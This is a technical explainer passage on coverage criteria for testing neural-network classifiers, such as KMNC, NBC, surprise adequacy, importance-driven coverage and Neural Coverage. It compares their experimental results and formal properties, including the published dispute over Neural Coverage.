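The score is the chance that two classes drawn at random according to the network's output probabilities would differ. It is 0.64 for probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and 0.34 for 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The tester labels the images with the highest scores first, because the network's predictions for them are the least certain.

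To compare rankings, the researchers plotted the share of errors found against the share of images examined and measured the area under the curve. They rescaled the area so that 1 means all the errors come first and 0 means they all come last. A random order scores 0.5 on average. The table gives the results for LeNet-5 on the 10,000 MNIST test images and on a pool that also contains 39,705 adversarial images. The coverage rankings use additional coverage.

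| Ranking | Test images | Time | With adversarial images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.984 | 0.45 s | 0.991 | 2 s |
| KMNC, k = 1,000 | 0.599 | 34,045 s | Not finished in 12 hours | – |
| NBC | 0.638 | 9 s | 0.339 | 40 s |
| SNAC | 0.639 | 9 s | 0.340 | 31 s |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.384 | 4 s | 0.307 | 16 s |

DeepGini's order is close to the best possible and took less than half a second to compute on the test images. KMNC with k = 1,000 took more than nine hours, and its order was only somewhat better than random. (This time comes from the paper's table, but according to its text, ranking MNIST by KMNC did not finish within 12 hours.) With k = 10,000, the ranking did not finish on either pool.

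KMNC needed 8,814 images to reach the maximum coverage of the test set, so it ranked nearly every image by the new sections that image added. Its low score therefore reflects the criterion itself, and whether an image reaches a new section evidently has little to do with whether the network misclassifies it.

The scores for NBC and SNAC are much less informative. NBC reached its maximum after 38 images and SNAC after 35, and nearly all the remaining images have no neuron outside its range, so they tie at zero. NBC and SNAC can therefore rank a few dozen images but give no guidance about the other 9,900 or so. Feng and colleagues say they break ties at random, which should scatter the scores around 0.5. But NBC and SNAC score between 0.637 and 0.639 on the test images at every margin, and so does neuron coverage at a threshold of 0. Such close agreement suggests that the program left tied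 images in some fixed order, and that the scores mostly reflect where the errors fell in that order.

Feng and colleagues also retrained networks on the first 1% to 10% of each ranking of adversarial images. Accuracy improved more with DeepGini's rankings than with the coverage-based ones.

Ranking by uncertainty can also miss errors, because a network can be confidently wrong. Cheng and colleagues' digit network, for example, confidently classified pictures of clothing as digits. DeepGini gives any image classified with a probability of at least 0.95 a score below 0.1, which puts it near the bottom of the list. NBC or SNAC might pick out some of the clothing pictures, because these pictures are unlike the training data. The DeepGini experiments don't test this, because every image in the pool belongs to one of the known classes.

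### Coverage as a sign of novelty

KMNC could still guide test generation even though it fails to rank images. A fuzzer checks each altered image for an error separately from the coverage criterion, so the criterion need not be related to errors, as long as keeping images that trigger new behaviour leads the search to more varied images. The LeNet-4 results are consistent with this but can't confirm it without a better random baseline.

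Xie and colleagues also suggest using the correctly classified images left in the queue as regression tests. After updating the network, a developer can run it on these images to check that the new version still handles what the old one did. A varied set is useful for this even if the network makes no errors on it at first.

The criteria can also help compare two versions of one network. Developers often quantize a network before putting it on a phone. Quantizing stores the network's numbers with less precision, which can change some predictions. If the two versions disagree on an image, quantization has changed the prediction, even if nobody knows the right label. An odd-looking image therefore does less harm here than in a search for errors. Xie and colleagues report that the corner-case criteria helped DeepHunter find defects introduced by quantization.

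A tester can also judge novelty by the distance between activation values, rather than by whether an input reaches a new section or region for a single neuron. TensorFuzz, as described in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), stores the activation values that earlier inputs produced and checks whether a new input's values lie within a set distance of any of them. The distance the tester chooses determines how different an input must be from all the earlier ones.

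## Criteria that measure neurons together

KMNC, NBC and SNAC measure each neuron separately and don't record which neuron values occur together. Suppose a layer has two neurons, u and v, each with a normal range of 0 to 10, and two test suites contain two tests each.

| Suite | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| A | u = 2, v = 3 | u = 8, v = 9 |
| B | u = 2, v = 9 | u = 8, v = 3 |

In both suites, u takes the values 2 and 8, and v takes 3 and 9. A and B therefore have the same KMNC at every k, and NBC and SNAC are zero for both. But the rest of the network receives different signals. A later neuron that adds u and v gets 5 and 17 from suite A, and 11 both times from suite B.

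Yuan and colleagues make the same point with a plot of two neurons' values, in which the images of one digit form a cloud. They argue that if the cloud were rotated by 90 degrees, the network would be behaving very differently, but coverage under criteria that treat neurons separately might hardly change. Suite B is likewise suite A rotated by 90 degrees around its centre.

Counting every combination of sections would distinguish the two suites, but LeNet-5 has 10^804 combinations at k = 1,000, so any usable criterion has to summarise them.

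### The most active neurons in each layer

*DeepGauge* itself contains two criteria that compare the neurons of a layer with each other. For each input x and layer i, Ma and colleagues take the k neurons with the highest activation values, written top_k(x, i). (This k has nothing to do with the number of sections.) Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are in their layer's top k on at least one test:

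TKNC(T, k) = |union of top_k(x, i) over all tests x in T and all layers i| / |N|

The other criterion, top-k neuron patterns, is a count rather than a percentage. An input's pattern lists the top k neurons of every layer, and the criterion counts the different patterns the test suite produces.

With k = 1, these criteria give different results for A and B. In A, neuron v has the higher value on both tests, so coverage is 50% and there is one pattern. In B, each neuron has the higher value on one test, so coverage is 100% and there are two patterns.

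Neither criterion needs profiling, but both compare neurons' raw values, so a neuron with a large range tends to rank highest. In the three-neuron layer used earlier, a is highest on all four tests, so top-1 coverage stays at 1/3 even with x4, which takes both a and b out of their normal ranges.

The number of patterns also depends heavily on k. With k = 1, LeNet-4 produced 787 patterns on the 10,000 original test images and 1,395 after Ma and colleagues added the JSMA images. With k = 3, it produced 9,301 patterns on the original images, and adding FGSM images raised the count to 18,515 for 20,000 images. At this setting, the pattern count mostly reflects the number of images, as it did for ResNet-50.

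Adding the CW images raised the number of top-1 patterns to 1,389, almost as many as with JSMA, but had no effect on LeNet-4's SNAC. Adding more ordinary images might also have raised the number of patterns this much.

### Distance from the training data

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, object that counting neurons outside their ranges loses how far outside they are. They treat all the activation values for one input as a single point, which they call its activation trace, and measure how unusual that point is compared with the traces of the training inputs. They propose two measures of this "surprise":

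- Likelihood-based surprise estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new one, and takes the negative logarithm of that density. The rarer the trace, the higher the surprise. To save computation, it uses one layer and leaves out neurons that hardly vary.
- Distance-based surprise applies to classifiers. It takes the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the same predicted class, then divides it by the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of another class. If the distances are 3 and 6, the surprise is 0.5.

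If u and v always rose and fell together in training, both tests in suite B would be surprising.

Surprise coverage divides the range from 0 to a chosen upper limit U into n equal buckets and measures the share of buckets that the tests reach. These buckets are like the sections in k-multisection coverage, but they divide the range of a single surprise value computed for each input, rather than the output range of each neuron. Each test fills at most one bucket, so 100 tests can cover at most 10% of 1,000 buckets.

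The upper limit is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising. It also excludes irrelevant inputs, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. Because surprise is reduced to one number, very different images fall in the same bucket if they lie equally far from the training data.

Surprise works well as a score for single inputs. Kim, Feldt and Yoo trained a simple detector on the surprise values of 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial images and tested it on 9,000 of each. Its best results were 100% on MNIST and 94.53% on CIFAR-10, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. Chen, Yan and colleagues found that surprise coverage tracked errors better than KMNC, NBC or SNAC did.

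Surprise coverage works less well as a measure of variety. Yuan and colleagues measured how many buckets different test suites covered beyond those covered by the training data, using a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. With distance-based surprise and buckets 0.1 wide, the real test images added 146 buckets, while an equal number of noisy copies of only 100 images added 307. Noise moves an image away from the training data, so a distance measure can be expected to reward it. The calculation is also slow because it compares every test with all the training traces, and it took more than 12 hours for one suite on ImageNet.

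### Combinations of a few important neurons

Another way to limit the number of combinations is to leave most neurons out. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, compute importance-driven coverage (IDC) as follows:

1. Choose a layer, by default the last hidden one.
2. For each training input, trace the network's output backwards and divide it among the neurons of each layer according to how much they contributed. A neuron's share depends on its activation value and the weights of its connections.
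3. Add up the shares over all training inputs and keep the m neurons with the highest totals.
4. Group each chosen neuron's training values into clusters. A standard score for the quality of a clustering determines how many.
5. List every combination that takes one cluster from each neuron.
6. Assign each test to the nearest combination, and divide the number of combinations reached by the total.

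If u and v each have a low and a high cluster, there are four combinations. Suite A reaches low–low and high–high, and suite B reaches the other two. Each suite scores 50% on its own. Adding B to A raises the score to 100%, so a tester can see that B adds something, whereas KMNC would not rise.

Because the clusters follow the data, they avoid most of the empty sections that KMNC produces, and the tester does not have to choose a number of sections. The tester does have to choose m, the number of neurons to combine, and coverage depends heavily on it. With two clusters per neuron, six neurons have 64 combinations, twelve have 4,096, and the 84 neurons in LeNet-5's last hidden layer have 1.9 × 10^25. The original MNIST test images covered 58.8% of LeNet-4's combinations at m = 6 but only 4.5% at m = 12.

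NBC and SNAC record values outside a neuron's normal range, but IDC assigns even values far outside that range to the nearest cluster. IDC also ignores neurons that it doesn't select as important.

Gerasimou and colleagues ran the kind of control that *DeepGauge* lacked. They added either attacked images or harmless noisy copies, of which the networks still classified 97.4% correctly on average. These are the results for LeNet-5:

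| Criterion | Original suite | + noise | + FGSM | + JSMA | + CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, m = 8 | 28.0% | 29.1% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 31.8% |
| KMNC, k = 1,000 | 69.2% | 71.5% | 79.6% | 74.3% | 70.6% |
| NBC | 7.6% | 10.0% | 40.7% | 12.8% | 7.6% |
| SNAC | 13.8% | 13.8% | 71.3% | 21.1% | 13.8% |
| Top-3 neuron coverage | 88.8% | 88.8% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 88.8% |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 54.9% | 57.3% | 83.5% | 85.7% | 61.2% |

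The CW results are interesting because CW's changes are so small. Harmless noise raised KMNC and NBC more than CW did, and SNAC did not change for either. IDC rose more with CW than with noise, including on LeNet-1 and LeNet-4. Distance-based surprise coverage rose more with CW than with noise only on LeNet-5.

This is fairly good evidence that combinations of neurons carry information about errors that the ranges of individual neurons don't. But the gap between CW and noise is only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points at m = 8, and in a related experiment the standard deviations between runs were about one point. All three networks are also small digit classifiers.

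A second experiment is less convincing. Gerasimou and colleagues added noise either to the pixels that mattered most for the network's decision or to random pixels, and IDC was slightly higher when they changed the important pixels. They had used relevance propagation to choose both those pixels and the neurons, so the difference is partly a result of the method.

### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues keep all the neurons and give up counting. Their criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely the values in a layer spread and how strongly its neurons vary together. It uses the covariance of two neurons, which is the average product of their deviations from their own means. Covariance is positive if the neurons rise together and negative if one falls when the other rises. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For a layer l with m_l neurons,

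NLC_l(T) = (1 / m_l²) × sum of |cov(n_i, n_j)| over all i and j from 1 to m_l

and NLC(T) is the sum of NLC_l(T) over all layers.

In suite A, u deviates from its mean by −3 and 3, and so does v. Both variances are 9 and the covariance is 9, so NLC is (9 + 9 + 9 + 9) / 4 = 9. The formula has no threshold or number of sections, but it needs a covariance for every pair of neurons in a layer, or about 16.8 million entries for a VGG-19 layer with 4,096 neurons.

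Suite B has a covariance of −9, but the formula takes absolute values, so both suites have an NLC of 9. Combining them leaves the variances at 9 but makes the covariance zero, so NLC drops to 18/4, or 4.5.

| | Suite A | Suite B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC, k = 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| IDC, two clusters per neuron | 50% | 50% | 100% |
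| NLC | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |

The suite that reaches every combination has half the NLC of either part, because the formula gives a higher score to neurons whose outputs rise and fall together. The example is artificial, and the turned cloud is only one of several in Yuan and colleagues' plot, so the covariance over all digits could change. Still, NLC doesn't reliably fix the problem that motivated it.

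NLC performed better in experiments than this suggests. Yuan and colleagues compared the real test images with two suites of noisy copies of 100 of them. One suite was the same size as the real test set, and the other was ten times as large. For all six pairs of network and dataset, NLC ranked the real images first and the smaller suite of copies last. The order was the same for film reviews. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the NLC value was 6,006 for the real images, 113 for the larger suite of copies and 11 for the smaller one.

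Kim and colleagues dispute that the copies are less varied. In their review, they compared histograms of activation values on CIFAR-10 and found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images stayed close to the full test set. Copies of 100 similar images differed from it almost 200 times as much. Histograms don't show which values occurred together, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the copies had as many combinations of values as the real images.

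NLC also worked well as a guide for fuzzing. On ResNet-50, images generated with NLC caused errors at a higher rate than those generated by random alteration or with any other criterion tested. Random alteration kept every altered image for further changes, which makes the comparison fairer than if it had always restarted from the originals. However, a guided run could try up to 50 alterations for each one it kept, so it may have used far more computing time. Kim and colleagues criticise much of the paper but call this part properly designed.

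### The dispute over sections

Yuan and colleagues object to dividing a neuron's output range into sections because this discards information and requires choosing k. They list eight requirements for a coverage criterion, including that it should treat neuron outputs as continuous, account for correlations between neurons and need no settings. They find that only their own criterion, NLC, meets all eight. This is weak support for NLC, because they developed the requirements and the criterion together.

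Kim and colleagues reply that NLC lacks a more important property, monotonicity. In their example, adding the values 5 and −5 to a neuron's existing values of 10 and −10 lowers the variance from 100 to 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues anticipated this and update NLC only when a new input raises it, so the result depends on the order of the tests. If 10 and −10 come first, the procedure ignores the other two values and NLC ends at 100. If 5 and −5 come first, NLC rises to 25 and then to 62.5.

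Kim and colleagues measured NLC on the same test images in 20 random orders. The lowest value was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% below on ImageNet. Differences of this size could easily reverse a comparison between two similar suites, but not Yuan and colleagues' ImageNet rankings, where the real images scored at least 14 times as high as the copies.

NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell from a value of 6,006 how much testing remains. It is summed over layers, and covariance grows with the square of the outputs, so a layer whose outputs are ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed over 89% of NLC in every network they measured, and they recommend reporting each layer separately.

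Kim and colleagues also suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume that the values occupy. For two neurons, the determinant is the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance. This gives 0 for suite A, 0 for suite B and 81 for both together, so the combined suite correctly scores highest. But the determinant is zero whenever a suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons, or when one neuron never varies. A layer with 4,096 neurons would need at least 4,097 tests to score above zero. They acknowledge that the determinant takes more computation and doesn't solve NLC's basic problems.

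Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, who helped write the critique, also devised surprise adequacy, which Yuan and colleagues had ranked below NLC. But the critique's counterexamples are simple arithmetic that anyone can check.

Yuan and colleagues are right that a criterion should consider neurons together, but it can do so and still use discrete regions. IDC, for example, counts combinations of clusters and keeps the properties that NLC lacks.

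### Monotonicity, order and bounds

These properties follow from the definitions of KMNC, NBC and SNAC. Let C(x) be the set of objectives (sections or corner-case regions) that test x reaches, and let M be the total number of objectives, which is k × |N| for KMNC, 2 × |N| for NBC and |N| for SNAC.

1. The suite T reaches C(T), the union of C(x) over all x in T. A union doesn't depend on order, and adding tests can't remove anything from it.
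2. C(T) is a subset of a fixed set of M objectives, so 0 ≤ |C(T)| / M ≤ 1.

The proof assumes that the network and the profiled ranges stay the same, but an objective can involve more than one neuron. The proof therefore also applies to top-k neuron coverage, to IDC, and to surprise coverage with a fixed upper limit.

Monotonicity can expose mistakes in published results. In Gerasimou and colleagues' experiment, LeNet-5's likelihood-based surprise coverage falls from 13.8% to 10.8% when they add noisy copies to the original suite. Adding inputs can't lower coverage if the buckets are fixed, so either the larger suite didn't contain the original one or something else changed between the measurements.

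A criterion can be monotonic, order-independent and bounded without being useful. For example, a tester could add up the pixel values of each image, keep the last three digits of the sum, and report what share of the 1,000 possible endings a suite produces. This measure has all three properties but doesn't involve the network.

Monotonicity also applies only when one suite contains the other, so it does not determine which of two separate suites is better, even if they are the same size.

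Even when the maximum coverage is known, it isn't safe to stop testing there, because a suite can reach it long before finding the errors. In Feng and colleagues' ranking, LeNet-5's NBC stopped rising after 38 test images, so most of the network's roughly 100 errors would be among the images that add no coverage.
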